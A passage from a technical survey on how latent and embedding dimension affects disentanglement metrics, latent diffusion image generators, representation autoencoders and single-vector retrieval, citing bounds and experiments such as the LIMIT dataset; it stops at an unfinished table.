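Researchers compute a score between 0 and 1 to judge whether an encoder has recovered the factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common scores on codes they constructed by hand, so they knew the right answer. Several scores failed when the number of outputs differed from the number of factors.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average correlation between factors and outputs after each factor is paired with a different output. DCI disentanglement measures whether each output matters for predicting only one factor, using a model trained to predict the factors from the outputs. The table gives some misleading results.

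| Constructed code | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten independent factors | a tenth of the factors | MCC 1.0 |
| Each factor spread over ten outputs | all the factors | MCC about 0.65 |
| All factors mixed, ten outputs per factor | all the factors, but entangled | DCI about 0.80 |
| Random noise | nothing | MCC 0.83 |

MCC gives a perfect score to the code that dropped nine factors because it leaves out factors without a matched output. It gives lower scores to codes that spread a factor over several outputs, because no single output correlates perfectly with the factor. An angle coded as its sine and cosine is scored lower for this reason, even though a continuous code for an angle needs two numbers. DCI should be low for mixed codes. It was about 0.42 with 1.5 outputs per factor, but it rose as the number of outputs grew.

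Noise can score highly on MCC because the method searches for the best match for each factor, and some outputs correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the largest chance correlation is about √(2 ln d / n) for d outputs and n samples. For 4,096 outputs and 500 samples this gives roughly 0.18, so the score of 0.83 probably reflects a very small sample. They recommend comparing the score with that of random codes of the same size.

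R², the score used in the 2021 simulation, was the most reliable in these tests. It stayed near zero for noise because it measures predictions on held-out samples. When a code kept only some of several independent factors, R² was close to the fraction kept, which matches the score of 0.2 for one output and five content factors. R² also doesn't depend on which output holds which factor, which suits block-identifiability, where any invertible mixture of the content counts as success.

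R² can still underestimate a code when the factors depend on each other. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a code that contains only temperature and current loses no information. In their tests, the predictor detected that a missing factor was redundant when it depended on one other factor, but not when it depended on two. A researcher who counted four factors in the circuit could therefore conclude that a complete two-dimensional code was too small.

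## Latent dimension in image generators

A contrastive encoder can discard style, but an image generator has to produce a complete picture, including its colours and textures. It can leave out only detail that people hardly notice. Most image generators therefore work with a code much smaller than the image, though some recent ones use a code as large as the image.

### Latent diffusion step by step

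Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the method that became the default. They first train an autoencoder to shrink images. A common version turns a 256 by 256 pixel image, which has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, into a 32 by 32 grid with four channels. The grid has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, a 48-fold reduction. Two other networks help train the autoencoder: one is used to compare features of the reconstruction with those of the original, and the other is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. A weak variational penalty keeps the latent values from becoming very large.

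Next, they freeze the autoencoder and train a diffusion model to generate its codes. In the version that most later work uses, each training step mixes a code x with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε.

t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network receives x_t and t, often with a class label or a text prompt, and predicts ε − x, called the velocity. Many combinations of code and noise can produce the same x_t, so the network learns to predict their average velocity.

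To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity, typically 50 or 100 times. The decoder then turns the finished code into pixels in one pass. The diffusion network runs at every step, so making its input smaller saves a lot of computation.

Rombach and colleagues trained diffusion models with autoencoders that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Every diffusion model had the same number of parameters and training steps. With factors of 1 and 2 the models learned slowly, and with 32 they soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had lost too much information. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. Image quality was measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a pretrained classifier represents them. Lower is better, and after two million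 steps the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the one trained on pixels. This shows that compression makes training more efficient, but because the training budget was small and fixed, it doesn't show that generators need compression.

*Optimal Stopping in Latent Diffusion Models* reports that the last denoising steps can make images worse, because the autoencoder discards some information during compression.

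### More channels improve reconstruction but not generation

Giving the code more channels can reduce the loss. Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, tested this with codes on a 16 by 16 grid. They trained a small and a large generator on each code for 80 epochs (passes through ImageNet). They also trained versions of the autoencoder whose codes had to resemble the features of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels.

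| Channels | Numbers in the code | Aligned with DINOv2? | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, small generator | Generation FID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | no | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 16 | 4,096 | yes | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | 8,192 | no | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 32 | 8,192 | yes | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | 16,384 | no | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 64 | 16,384 | yes | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

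Increasing the latent channels from 16 to 64 without alignment more than halved the reconstruction FID but roughly doubled the generation FID. Larger generators narrowed the gap between 16 and 32 channels but did not close it even at 1.6 billion parameters.

The alignment loss has two parts. One penalises a code vector if its cosine similarity to the DINOv2 feature at the same position is below 0.5, after a linear map matches their sizes. The other compares similarities within the image, so that positions with similar features also get similar codes. With this loss, the 32-channel code gave better reconstruction than the unaligned 16-channel code, and better generation with both generators. The conflict between reconstruction and generation therefore does not depend on the number of channels alone. Alignment also helped at 64 channels, but generation remained worse than with 16.

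*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) gives a reason for the conflict between reconstruction and generation. A decoder can reconstruct images more easily when their codes are well separated, but a diffusion model does better when the codes overlap, because a generated code that lands between two training codes then still decodes to a plausible image.

Yao and colleagues suggest that alignment works by spreading the codes more evenly, and among codes with the same number of channels, the more even ones gave better images. But evenness can't be the whole explanation, because the small generator did no better with the aligned 64-channel codes than with the unaligned 32-channel ones, even though the aligned codes were much more even.

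### Generating a code as large as the image

If resembling pretrained features helps, a generator could produce those features directly. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They froze a DINOv2 encoder, trained a decoder to turn its features back into pixels, and trained a diffusion model on the features. They call the frozen encoder and trained decoder together a representation autoencoder.

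DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors, or tokens, of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as a 256 by 256 colour image has, so d equals D. (The encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide, so it presumably works on a version of the image scaled to 224 by 224. If so, the code is about 31% larger than the encoder's input.)

Despite its size, this code preserves pixels less accurately than the standard code with 4,096 numbers. *RecTok* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.98 decibels against 26.04, which corresponds to about five times the squared error. The decoder's training may account for some of this difference. The reconstructions have a better FID (0.49 against 0.62), which means they look realistic. The features also contain information about what the image shows. A linear classifier reaches 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet with them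 and about 8% with the standard code.

The larger code does not necessarily take longer to generate. These generators use a type of network called a transformer, whose running time depends mainly on the number of tokens. The larger code has 256 tokens, and generators for the standard code usually group its positions into 256 tokens too.

The method failed at first. A large generator scored 23.08 on the DINOv2 features, compared with 7.13 on the standard code (lower is better), and a small generator produced no recognisable images. Zheng and colleagues then made four changes.

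The first was to make the network's width, the number of values it uses internally for each token, at least as large as the number of values in a token. When they trained generators to reproduce a single image, widening the network helped but deepening it hardly did. They also proved a lower bound on the loss. The last layer is linear, so a network of width w can only produce predictions in a w-dimensional subspace. As in principal component analysis, the squared error is then at least the sum of the eigenvalues left out, here those of the covariance of the velocity ε − x. With a single image, x is constant, so all the variance comes from the noise ε, which is equally strong in every direction. For tokens with n values, the average loss is therefore at least (n − w)/n.

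| Network width | Numbers per token | Lowest possible loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 384 | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 768 | 0 | 0.02 |

The measured losses are close to the bound. The network has to predict the noise as well as the features, and the noise does not have a low intrinsic dimension even if the features do.

The second change was to train with more noise. If 48 numbers carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √48, or about 6.9. A larger code therefore stays recognisable at noise levels that would obscure a small one. Zheng and colleagues compensated by multiplying the ratio of noise to signal, t/(1 − t), by √(196,608/4,096) = √48, which moves t = 0.5 to about 0.87. This reduced the generation FID from 23.08 to 4.81.

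Third, they added noise to the codes when training the decoder, so that it would tolerate the generator's small errors. The generation FID improved to 4.28, while the reconstruction FID rose from 0.49 to 0.57. Finally, they added a shallow but very wide set of layers at the end of the generator, which reduced the generation FID to 2.16 without the extra computation of widening the whole network.

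The next table compares generators that use compressed codes with the result after long training. Guidance is a sampling technique that pushes each prediction away from a weaker one, such as a prediction made without the class label.

| Code | Numbers | Epochs | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 4,096 | 1,400 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| Aligned with DINOv2, 32 channels | 8,192 | 800 | 2.17 | 1.35 |
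| DINOv2 features | 196,608 | 800 | 1.51 | 1.13 |

The last generator also has more parameters than the others (839 million against 675 million), and the first lacks several later improvements to training. Still, the generator with a code 24 times larger than its closest competitor's produced better images after the same number of epochs.

### Generating pixels directly

The width condition depends on what the network predicts. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, trained transformers on raw pixels, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens, and had them predict the clean image x instead of the noise or the velocity. The velocity then follows from

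ε − x = (x_t − x)/t.

The noisy input x_t enters this formula directly, so the noise reaches the result without having to pass through the network.

Predicting the clean image gave an FID of 8.62 (lower is better) when each patch had 768 numbers and the network was 768 wide. Predicting the velocity gave 97, and predicting the noise gave 372. All three methods worked about equally well on images of 64 by 64 pixels, where each patch had only 48 numbers. This may be why earlier researchers, who mostly used small codes, saw little difference between the three methods.

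Li and He also enlarged the patches to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They kept the network's width at 768, a sixteenth of the patch size, and the FID was 4.82, compared with 4.37 for a matching network on 256 by 256 images. With patches of 768 numbers, first passing each patch through a linear layer of 32 to 512 numbers improved the FID by up to 1.3.

They explain these results by the manifold hypothesis, since clean images have few intrinsic dimensions and noise has many, but it may be enough for the images to lie near a flat subspace. Zheng and colleagues' bound still applies when the network predicts x, but it then uses the eigenvalues of the data. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, found that 21 principal components hold 95% of the variance of pixel patches with 588 numbers.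 A narrow network can therefore predict most of a patch even if the data don't lie on a curved manifold. DINOv2 features need 594 of their 768 components to reach 95%, so width probably matters more for them.

Li and He's largest pixel generator, with two billion parameters, reached an FID of 1.82 with guidance. This is better than the score with the standard compressed code but worse than the scores with the aligned code or the DINOv2 features. The generator used no pretrained model, which is an advantage for data such as molecules or weather, where a good autoencoder may be hard to design. *PixelDiT2* (2026) combines the two approaches by generating pixels using features from a frozen encoder.

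### Larger codes in 2026

Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, tested whether wide features also work for generating images from text. Their encoder turns a 224 by 224 image into 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers each. The total, 294,912, is almost twice as many numbers as the image contains, so the code is overcomplete. Generators with 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters learned faster from these features than from the compressed code of FLUX, a leading image generator, and produced images that matched their prompts better.

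The adjustment for noise remained essential. Without it, the score on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts, fell from 49.6 to 23.6. The extra wide layers no longer made much difference at 2.4 billion parameters, because networks of that size are already wider than a token. Training the decoder on noisy codes also made little difference in the end. Reconstruction was still the weak point, especially for written text, where the FID was 1.62 compared with 0.64 for the FLUX code.

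Two papers address the reconstruction problem. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds back low-level detail that the frozen features lack. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, sum the features from several layers of the encoder, because the earlier layers keep more spatial detail than the last one. This doesn't change the size of the code, which is 262,144 numbers for their encoder. With this and other changes, they reached an FID of 1.06 with guidance after only 80 epochs.

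### Compressing the features again

Other researchers have gone back to smaller codes, but they compress the pretrained features instead of the pixels. Calvo-González and Fleuret trained a variational autoencoder that turns the 256 DINOv2 tokens into 32 tokens of 128 numbers, for a total of 4,096, the same as the standard code. A generator trained on these tokens needs about an eighth of the computation per step and reached an FID of 1.85 with guidance. That is worse than the 1.13 for the full features but better than the 2.27 for the standard code. Newer training methods probably contributed to the improvement over the standard code.

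Most of the 32 tokens each describe one region of the image, which suggests a simpler method. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret, 2026) merges each block of neighbouring tokens into one with a learned linear map plus a constant, trained together with the image decoder. It tests this method on the features that Singh and colleagues use.

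| Code | Numbers | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 262,144 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Blocks of 2 by 2 merged | 65,536 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 3.7 times |
| Blocks of 4 by 4 merged | 16,384 | 8.16 | 1.44 | 9.0 times |

With guidance, a code a quarter of the size was almost as good as the full one. Without guidance it was clearly worse, so the smaller code was harder to model. Averaging each block of four tokens instead gave a better FID without guidance (1.70) and a worse one with it (1.29).

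Averaging also led to higher image classification accuracy than the learned map at every level of compression. The learned map had to help the decoder restore pixels, so this result fits the earlier evidence that reconstruction does little to favour the information a classifier needs.

Similar methods are spreading to video. *Motion Beyond Pixels* (2026) compresses DINO features before generating from them, on the grounds that many directions in the full feature space contribute little and make training harder. *SlotDiT* (Plepi and Behnke, 2026) compares several codes for robot videos in the same kind of generator. The robot completed its task more often in videos generated with the most compact code, which uses one vector per object, but videos generated with codes from pixel autoencoders often looked better.

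### Dimension and structure

Codes of the same size can differ greatly in how easily a generator learns them. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training their generators on raw pixels cut into 256 patches of 768 numbers each, the same number and size of tokens as the DINOv2 features. After 80 epochs, the generator with the extra wide layers had an FID of 30.56 on pixels and 2.16 on features. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the generators predicted the velocity, which Li and He found works badly on large pixel patches.

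Comparisons between pretrained encoders avoid this problem. Singh and colleagues trained the same generator on features from DINOv2 and from MoCo v3, an older contrastive model. Both use 768 numbers per token, but the FID after 20 epochs was 3.75 for DINOv2 and 13.84 for MoCo v3. Across 27 encoders, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features correlated at 0.81 with the quality of the generated images. Features that make images easier to classify also seem easier to generate.

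Dimension still has an effect of its own. Zheng and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv2, with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per token. With an ordinary generator wider than any of these tokens, the images got worse as the tokens grew, with FIDs of 3.50, 4.28 and 6.09. Adding the wide layers lowered the FIDs to 2.42, 2.16 and 2.73, and the middle size was best. Much of the disadvantage of larger tokens therefore came from the design of the generator.

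Adding channels can even improve generation if the code and generator are suitable. Shi and colleagues trained an encoder whose codes had to predict a pretrained model's features even with noise added. As they increased the channels from 16 to 128, the reconstruction FID fell from 0.74 to 0.65 and the generation FID from 2.75 to 2.27. Yao and colleagues had found that more channels made generation worse. The code alone can't explain the reversal, because Shi and colleagues also used the wide layers and noise adjustment of Zheng and colleagues. Training that generator on the unaligned codes of Yao and colleagues would show how much of the old trade-off came from the codes and how much from generators designed for small codes.

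## Embedding dimension in search

A search engine only has to rank the right documents first, whereas an image generator has to draw a whole picture from its latent code. In single-vector search, an encoder turns each document into one vector, called its embedding, and the engine stores these vectors in an index. A query encoder turns each query into a vector of the same size, and the engine ranks the documents by the inner product of their vectors with the query's. Most systems scale every vector to length 1, so scores lie between −1 and 1.

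The engine computes the document vectors before it receives a query, so each document's d numbers have to serve every possible query. Common embeddings have between a few hundred and 4,096 dimensions, while a collection may hold billions of documents, so d may limit which sets of documents a query can rank at the top.

### A lower bound on the number of dimensions

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions an engine needs if every set of k documents out of N must be the top result for some query. They require each of the k relevant documents to score at least 2γ higher than every other document, and call γ the margin. They prove that

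d ≥ log C(N,k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(N,k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into a ball. Take two different sets S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Because the sets have the same size, S contains a document i that T lacks, and T contains a document j that S lacks. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. If v_i and v_j are the document vectors, adding these two conditions gives

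(u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries. Each of the C(N,k) sets needs its own query, so C(N,k) can be at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d.

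Weller and colleagues calculate the bound for γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in score:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 |

The bound grows almost in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of N, so increasing the collection from a million documents to ten billion less than doubles it.

For k = 1,000 and a million documents the bound is 3,296, and Weller and colleagues conclude that such requirements already exceed what web search uses. However, a gap of 0.2 isn't always possible. If all document vectors were perpendicular, the best query for k of them would point along their sum, scoring 1/√k with each and 0 with the rest. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a large collection no arrangement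 can do noticeably better for every set of k documents. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for k above about 25, however many dimensions the vectors have, so no embedding can meet the requirement behind the figures for k = 100. With the largest possible gap for k = 100, which is 0.1, the formula gives 335 dimensions for a million documents.

### The LIMIT dataset

To see whether real models run into such limits, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, such as quokkas and apples. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, and exactly two people do. These pairs all come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The other 49,954 documents are never correct answers. A small version of the dataset contains only the documents for those 46 people.

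The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents that a model places among its top 100 or top 2 results.

| Model | Dimensions | Recall at 100, all documents | Recall at 2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
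| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 128 per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | one per word | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The last two systems do not use a single dense vector. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps one vector per token. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities. BM25, a much older method, counts the query's words in each document and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it uses a very long vector with one dimension per word and mostly zero entries. BM25 does well on LIMIT because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding.

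Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read long inputs, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them with the 46 documents. The queries are therefore easy for a model that can read them together with the documents.

Weller and colleagues found that keeping only the first part of each embedding lowered performance on LIMIT. Promptriever's recall at 100 fell from 18.9% with 4,096 dimensions to 0.1% with 32. This is weak evidence about dimension, because cutting a vector short removes information that a model trained at the smaller size might have kept. Recall also ranges from 4.8% to 18.9% among the four models with 4,096 dimensions, so something other than dimension has a large effect on it.

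### Whether the bound explains the failures

For the 46-document version, the bound at γ = 0.1 is only 3 dimensions. A lower bound may be far below the number needed, so Weller and colleagues also tested a best case. Without using text or encoders, they gave each document and query its own vector and adjusted the vectors directly to make all the rankings correct. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 documents. The embedding models have between 85 and 341 times as many, but the best of them placed only 54.3% of the relevant documents in the top two.

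The need to read text does not explain the difference either. When Weller and colleagues trained a text encoder on the test queries themselves, a version with 32 outputs reached a recall at 2 of 85.5%. This was not a fair test of search, but it shows that 32 numbers can hold most of the answers.

LIMIT also has a simple solution with a comfortable margin. The dataset mentions 1,850 different things to like, and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that one dimension for each is always enough. A document that lists 48 things then has 1/√48, or about 0.14, in each of the 48 matching dimensions and zero elsewhere. A query for one of these things scores about 0.14 with the documents that list it and 0 with all others. Five of the six embedding models have more than 1,850 dimensions.

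The bound is correct, but it can't be the reason these models fail on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models do much worse than the best case and suggest "other architectural weaknesses" as a cause. They still expect dimension to be a barrier in web search, partly because of how the best case scaled. They repeated the experiment with up to 45 dimensions, which handled all pairs of about 600 documents, and fitted a cubic curve to the results. The curve predicts a limit of about 250 million documents at 4,096 dimensions, but that is about 90 times the largest dimension tested. The curve also describes what one optimisation procedure could find, which is much less than geometry allows.

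### Without a margin, 2k dimensions are enough

If relevant documents only have to score higher than the others, by however little, the necessary number of dimensions doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Give each document a different number t and use the vector

(t, t², t³, …, t^(2k)).

These vectors lie on what mathematicians call the moment curve. To retrieve k documents with the numbers t₁ to t_k, take the polynomial

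p(t) = −(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² … (t − t_k)².

The polynomial is zero at the k relevant documents and negative at all others. Because its highest power is 2k, its value at any document is the inner product of its non-constant coefficients with the document's vector, plus the constant term. The constant term is the same for every document, so a query vector made of the other coefficients ranks the k relevant documents first.

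With k = 1, the documents lie on the parabola (t, t²). The coefficients of t and t² in −(t − 3)² = −t² + 6t − 9 give the query vector for document 3, (6, −1). Documents 2, 3 and 4 then score 8, 9 and 8.

LIMIT has two relevant documents per query, so four dimensions are enough, or five if all vectors must have length 1. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) explains this with geometry that goes back to David Gale. In four dimensions, any number of points on the moment curve can be the corners of a convex shape with an edge between every two corners, which is impossible in three dimensions with five or more corners. More generally, if each query has k relevant documents and the collection has at least 3k + 1 documents, at least 2k dimensions are needed.

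The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues, from August 2025, had a bound with no margin. They now note that the quantity behind that bound depends only on k, so the bound could not show that larger collections need more dimensions. The current version, from March 2026, relies on the margin instead.

The moment curve saves dimensions at the cost of precision, much like storing two numbers in one by alternating their digits. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculate that a version with 2k + 1 dimensions guarantees a margin of only

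(2N)^(−2k) · (2k)^(−1/4).

For k = 2, the estimated margin is about 10^−8 with 46 documents and 7 × 10^−21 with 50,000. The true margin may be somewhat larger, but 32-bit floating-point numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so rounding could easily change the ranking.

### A large margin at logarithmic cost

A useful embedding needs a margin that survives rounding and small changes to a document. Bangachev and colleagues asked how many dimensions this takes. Let m be the best margin that vectors could achieve for a given set of queries and documents with unlimited dimensions. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to

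log N / m²

is enough to come within any chosen percentage of m. If every set of k documents must be retrievable, m is about 1/(2√k), so the number of dimensions is proportional to k log N.

An older proof applied a random projection, the method of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to the ideal vectors of both queries and documents. It had to preserve the inner product of every query with every document, and since there are C(N,k) queries, this took about k² log N dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues project only the documents and then show that suitable queries must exist. If the vectors of all documents irrelevant to a given query are reversed and those of the relevant documents are kept, a query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. Any such average is close to a plain average of only about 1/m² of the vectors, so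 the projection only has to preserve the lengths of these plain averages. This takes fewer dimensions because the lengths only have to be right to within a fixed percentage, whereas the older proof had to keep the error in every inner product below m, which is small when k is large.

They also prove that no embedding can do much better. A margin on the order of 1/√k requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(N/k). Weller and colleagues' bound was lower by a factor of about log k.

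For a fixed k, doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly squares the number of documents that vectors can handle at the same margin, whereas under a cubic curve it would only multiply that number by eight. Part of the difference may come from the training loss. Weller and colleagues optimised their free vectors with InfoNCE. Bangachev and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and training with the sigmoid loss produced correct rankings in far fewer dimensions.

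A designer can't use the theorem to choose between 500 dimensions and 5,000, because its constant is unspecified and may grow as the fourth power of the required accuracy. Coming within 10% of the best margin could therefore take 625 times as many dimensions as coming within 50%. Like the moment curve, the theorem shows only that good vectors exist, but a search engine has to compute them from text it has never seen.

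### Unfamiliar documents and distractors

S and colleagues looked for other causes of failure on LIMIT, using a small Qwen3 embedding model with 1,024 dimensions. They first suspected the wording, because "iced tea" and "black tea" share a token and have related meanings. Replacing the things people like with unrelated single-token nouns raised the model's recall at 10 only from 1.2% to 3.1%. The same change raised a multi-vector model's recall at 2 from 27% to 97%.

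Next they trained the model on some of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the rest, because embedding models rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training. Recall at 10 rose from 1.2% to 39.7%. Weller and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment, in which training on examples with different likes raised recall at 10 to no more than 2.8%.

How S and colleagues split the data probably explains much of the disagreement. Their training and test queries have the same 46 documents as answers. A model that learned only to rank these 46 first, in random order, would have a recall at 10 of 22% and a recall at 50 of 100%. The trained model's recall at 50 was 100%, so about half of its improvement in recall at 10 could come from this shortcut. Training on queries for two things at once gave better evidence of learning. Recall at 10 on LIMIT reached 57%, while recall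 at 50 was 86%, so that model had not simply memorised the 46 documents.

Both kinds of training made the model worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of web search questions, its recall at 100 fell from 63% to 38% after training on LIMIT and to 23% after training on the two-part queries. The multi-vector model learned LIMIT perfectly and lost only about one percentage point on MS MARCO.

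S and colleagues also studied distractors, irrelevant documents that can outscore the relevant one by accident. This becomes more likely as a collection grows. When they added a million unrelated passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings.

They describe this effect with a simple model in which each thing has a random direction in d dimensions and a document's vector is the sum of its things' directions, scaled to length 1. If a document lists n things, it scores about 1/√n on a matching query, while the scores of irrelevant documents scatter around zero by about 1/√d. The chance that a given irrelevant document outscores the matching one falls exponentially with d/n. For the multi-vector version it falls with d/log n, so long documents raise the chance of this error much less.

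Dimension matters in this model, but it doesn't explain the results on LIMIT. With n = 48 and d = 4,096, a match scores 0.14 and the scatter is 0.016, so search with random directions would answer almost every query correctly. Trained embeddings are less well separated than random ones. In the Qwen3 model, the vectors for "feta cheese" and "wrestling" were 62 degrees apart, while random directions would be close to 90. Training on LIMIT should have separated them, but it reduced the angle to 45 degrees.

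### When the query encoder is the obstacle

The document vectors in a search index may be good enough even if the query encoder cannot make use of them. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that would rank the query's known relevant documents first. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors achieved at least 95% recall, even with document vectors from DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a collection of COVID research in which a typical query has over 500 relevant documents.

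Actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. After training, they did very well on queries they had seen and badly on new ones. On BRIGHT, a group of datasets whose questions require reasoning, a larger Qwen3 model averaged 98% on training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, it found 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries, hardly more than the 4.3% expected from guessing among the 46 documents, while a multi-vector model found 99.8%.

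These results show that the number of dimensions rarely limits retrieval, but they don't show that the document vectors are well arranged. When a query has only a few relevant documents, even random document vectors would usually pass the same test, because using the sum of the relevant documents' vectors as the query vector would retrieve them. However, no encoder could predict where a new document belongs among random vectors. The document vectors may therefore be partly at fault, and Wikum and colleagues add that better training might narrow the gap.

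They also prove that a good query encoder can exist and yet be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, a query is a set of keywords, and each document has a binary code. A hidden rule turns the query into a code too, setting each digit by whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. The relevant documents are those whose codes are closest to the query's. Changing one keyword can change the query's code completely, so similar queries can have very different relevant documents.

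A small neural network can compute this rule exactly. But to beat random guessing, a learner given only approximate averages over the training data needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. Under certain conditions, such learners include the usual gradient training. The result doesn't apply to every method, because solving a system of linear equations recovers the rule quickly from individual examples. Real queries are also unlikely to follow such a rule, so the theorem shows that this kind of obstacle is possible, but it may not explain the poor scores.

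### Where one vector is too few

Single vectors are severely limited on some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct queries and documents for which any single-vector embedding that ranks all the relevant documents first must be exponentially large, whereas multi-vector embeddings can be moderate in size. The moment curve shows that about 2k dimensions are always enough for k relevant documents, so some queries in these tasks must have an enormous number of relevant documents. Single-vector models did poorly on the authors' benchmark, ANDOR, and improved only marginally with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

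Single vectors can also need many dimensions to reproduce a multi-vector model's scores. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when documents have up to m vectors each, the number of dimensions needed to get every score right to within ε is, in the worst case, m raised to a power that grows almost as fast as 1/ε².

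Less accurate scores are often good enough for search. Multi-vector search is slow because it compares every token of the query with every token of a document. *LEMUR* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos, 2026) trains a small network to approximate these scores with single vectors of 2,048 dimensions. The engine uses the approximate scores to choose candidates and computes exact scores only for those.

### A measured scaling law

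The theorems concern the hardest sets of queries, but most people choosing an embedding dimension want to know how it affects ordinary searches. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured this by training 13 language models of different sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each with a range of embedding dimensions. Seven came from the BERT family and six from the newer Ettin family. The dimensions ran from 32 to 28,672, up to 16 times the width of the network.

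They measured a loss like InfoNCE, in which the model has to pick out a relevant passage from 256 random ones. For each model, the loss closely followed

L(d) = A/d^α + δ,

where δ is the loss that remains however large d becomes. On a combined set of 150 web search queries with thorough relevance labels, the exponent α was between 1.21 and 1.73 for BERT models and between 0.75 and 1.05 for Ettin models. The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in every case. On MS MARCO it fitted nearly as well, except for the largest Ettin model, where it explained only 53%. The losses of that model were so low that noise had more influence.

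The fitted formulas for two of the models give these losses on the 150 queries:

| Embedding dimension | BERT, 41 million parameters | Ettin, 149 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
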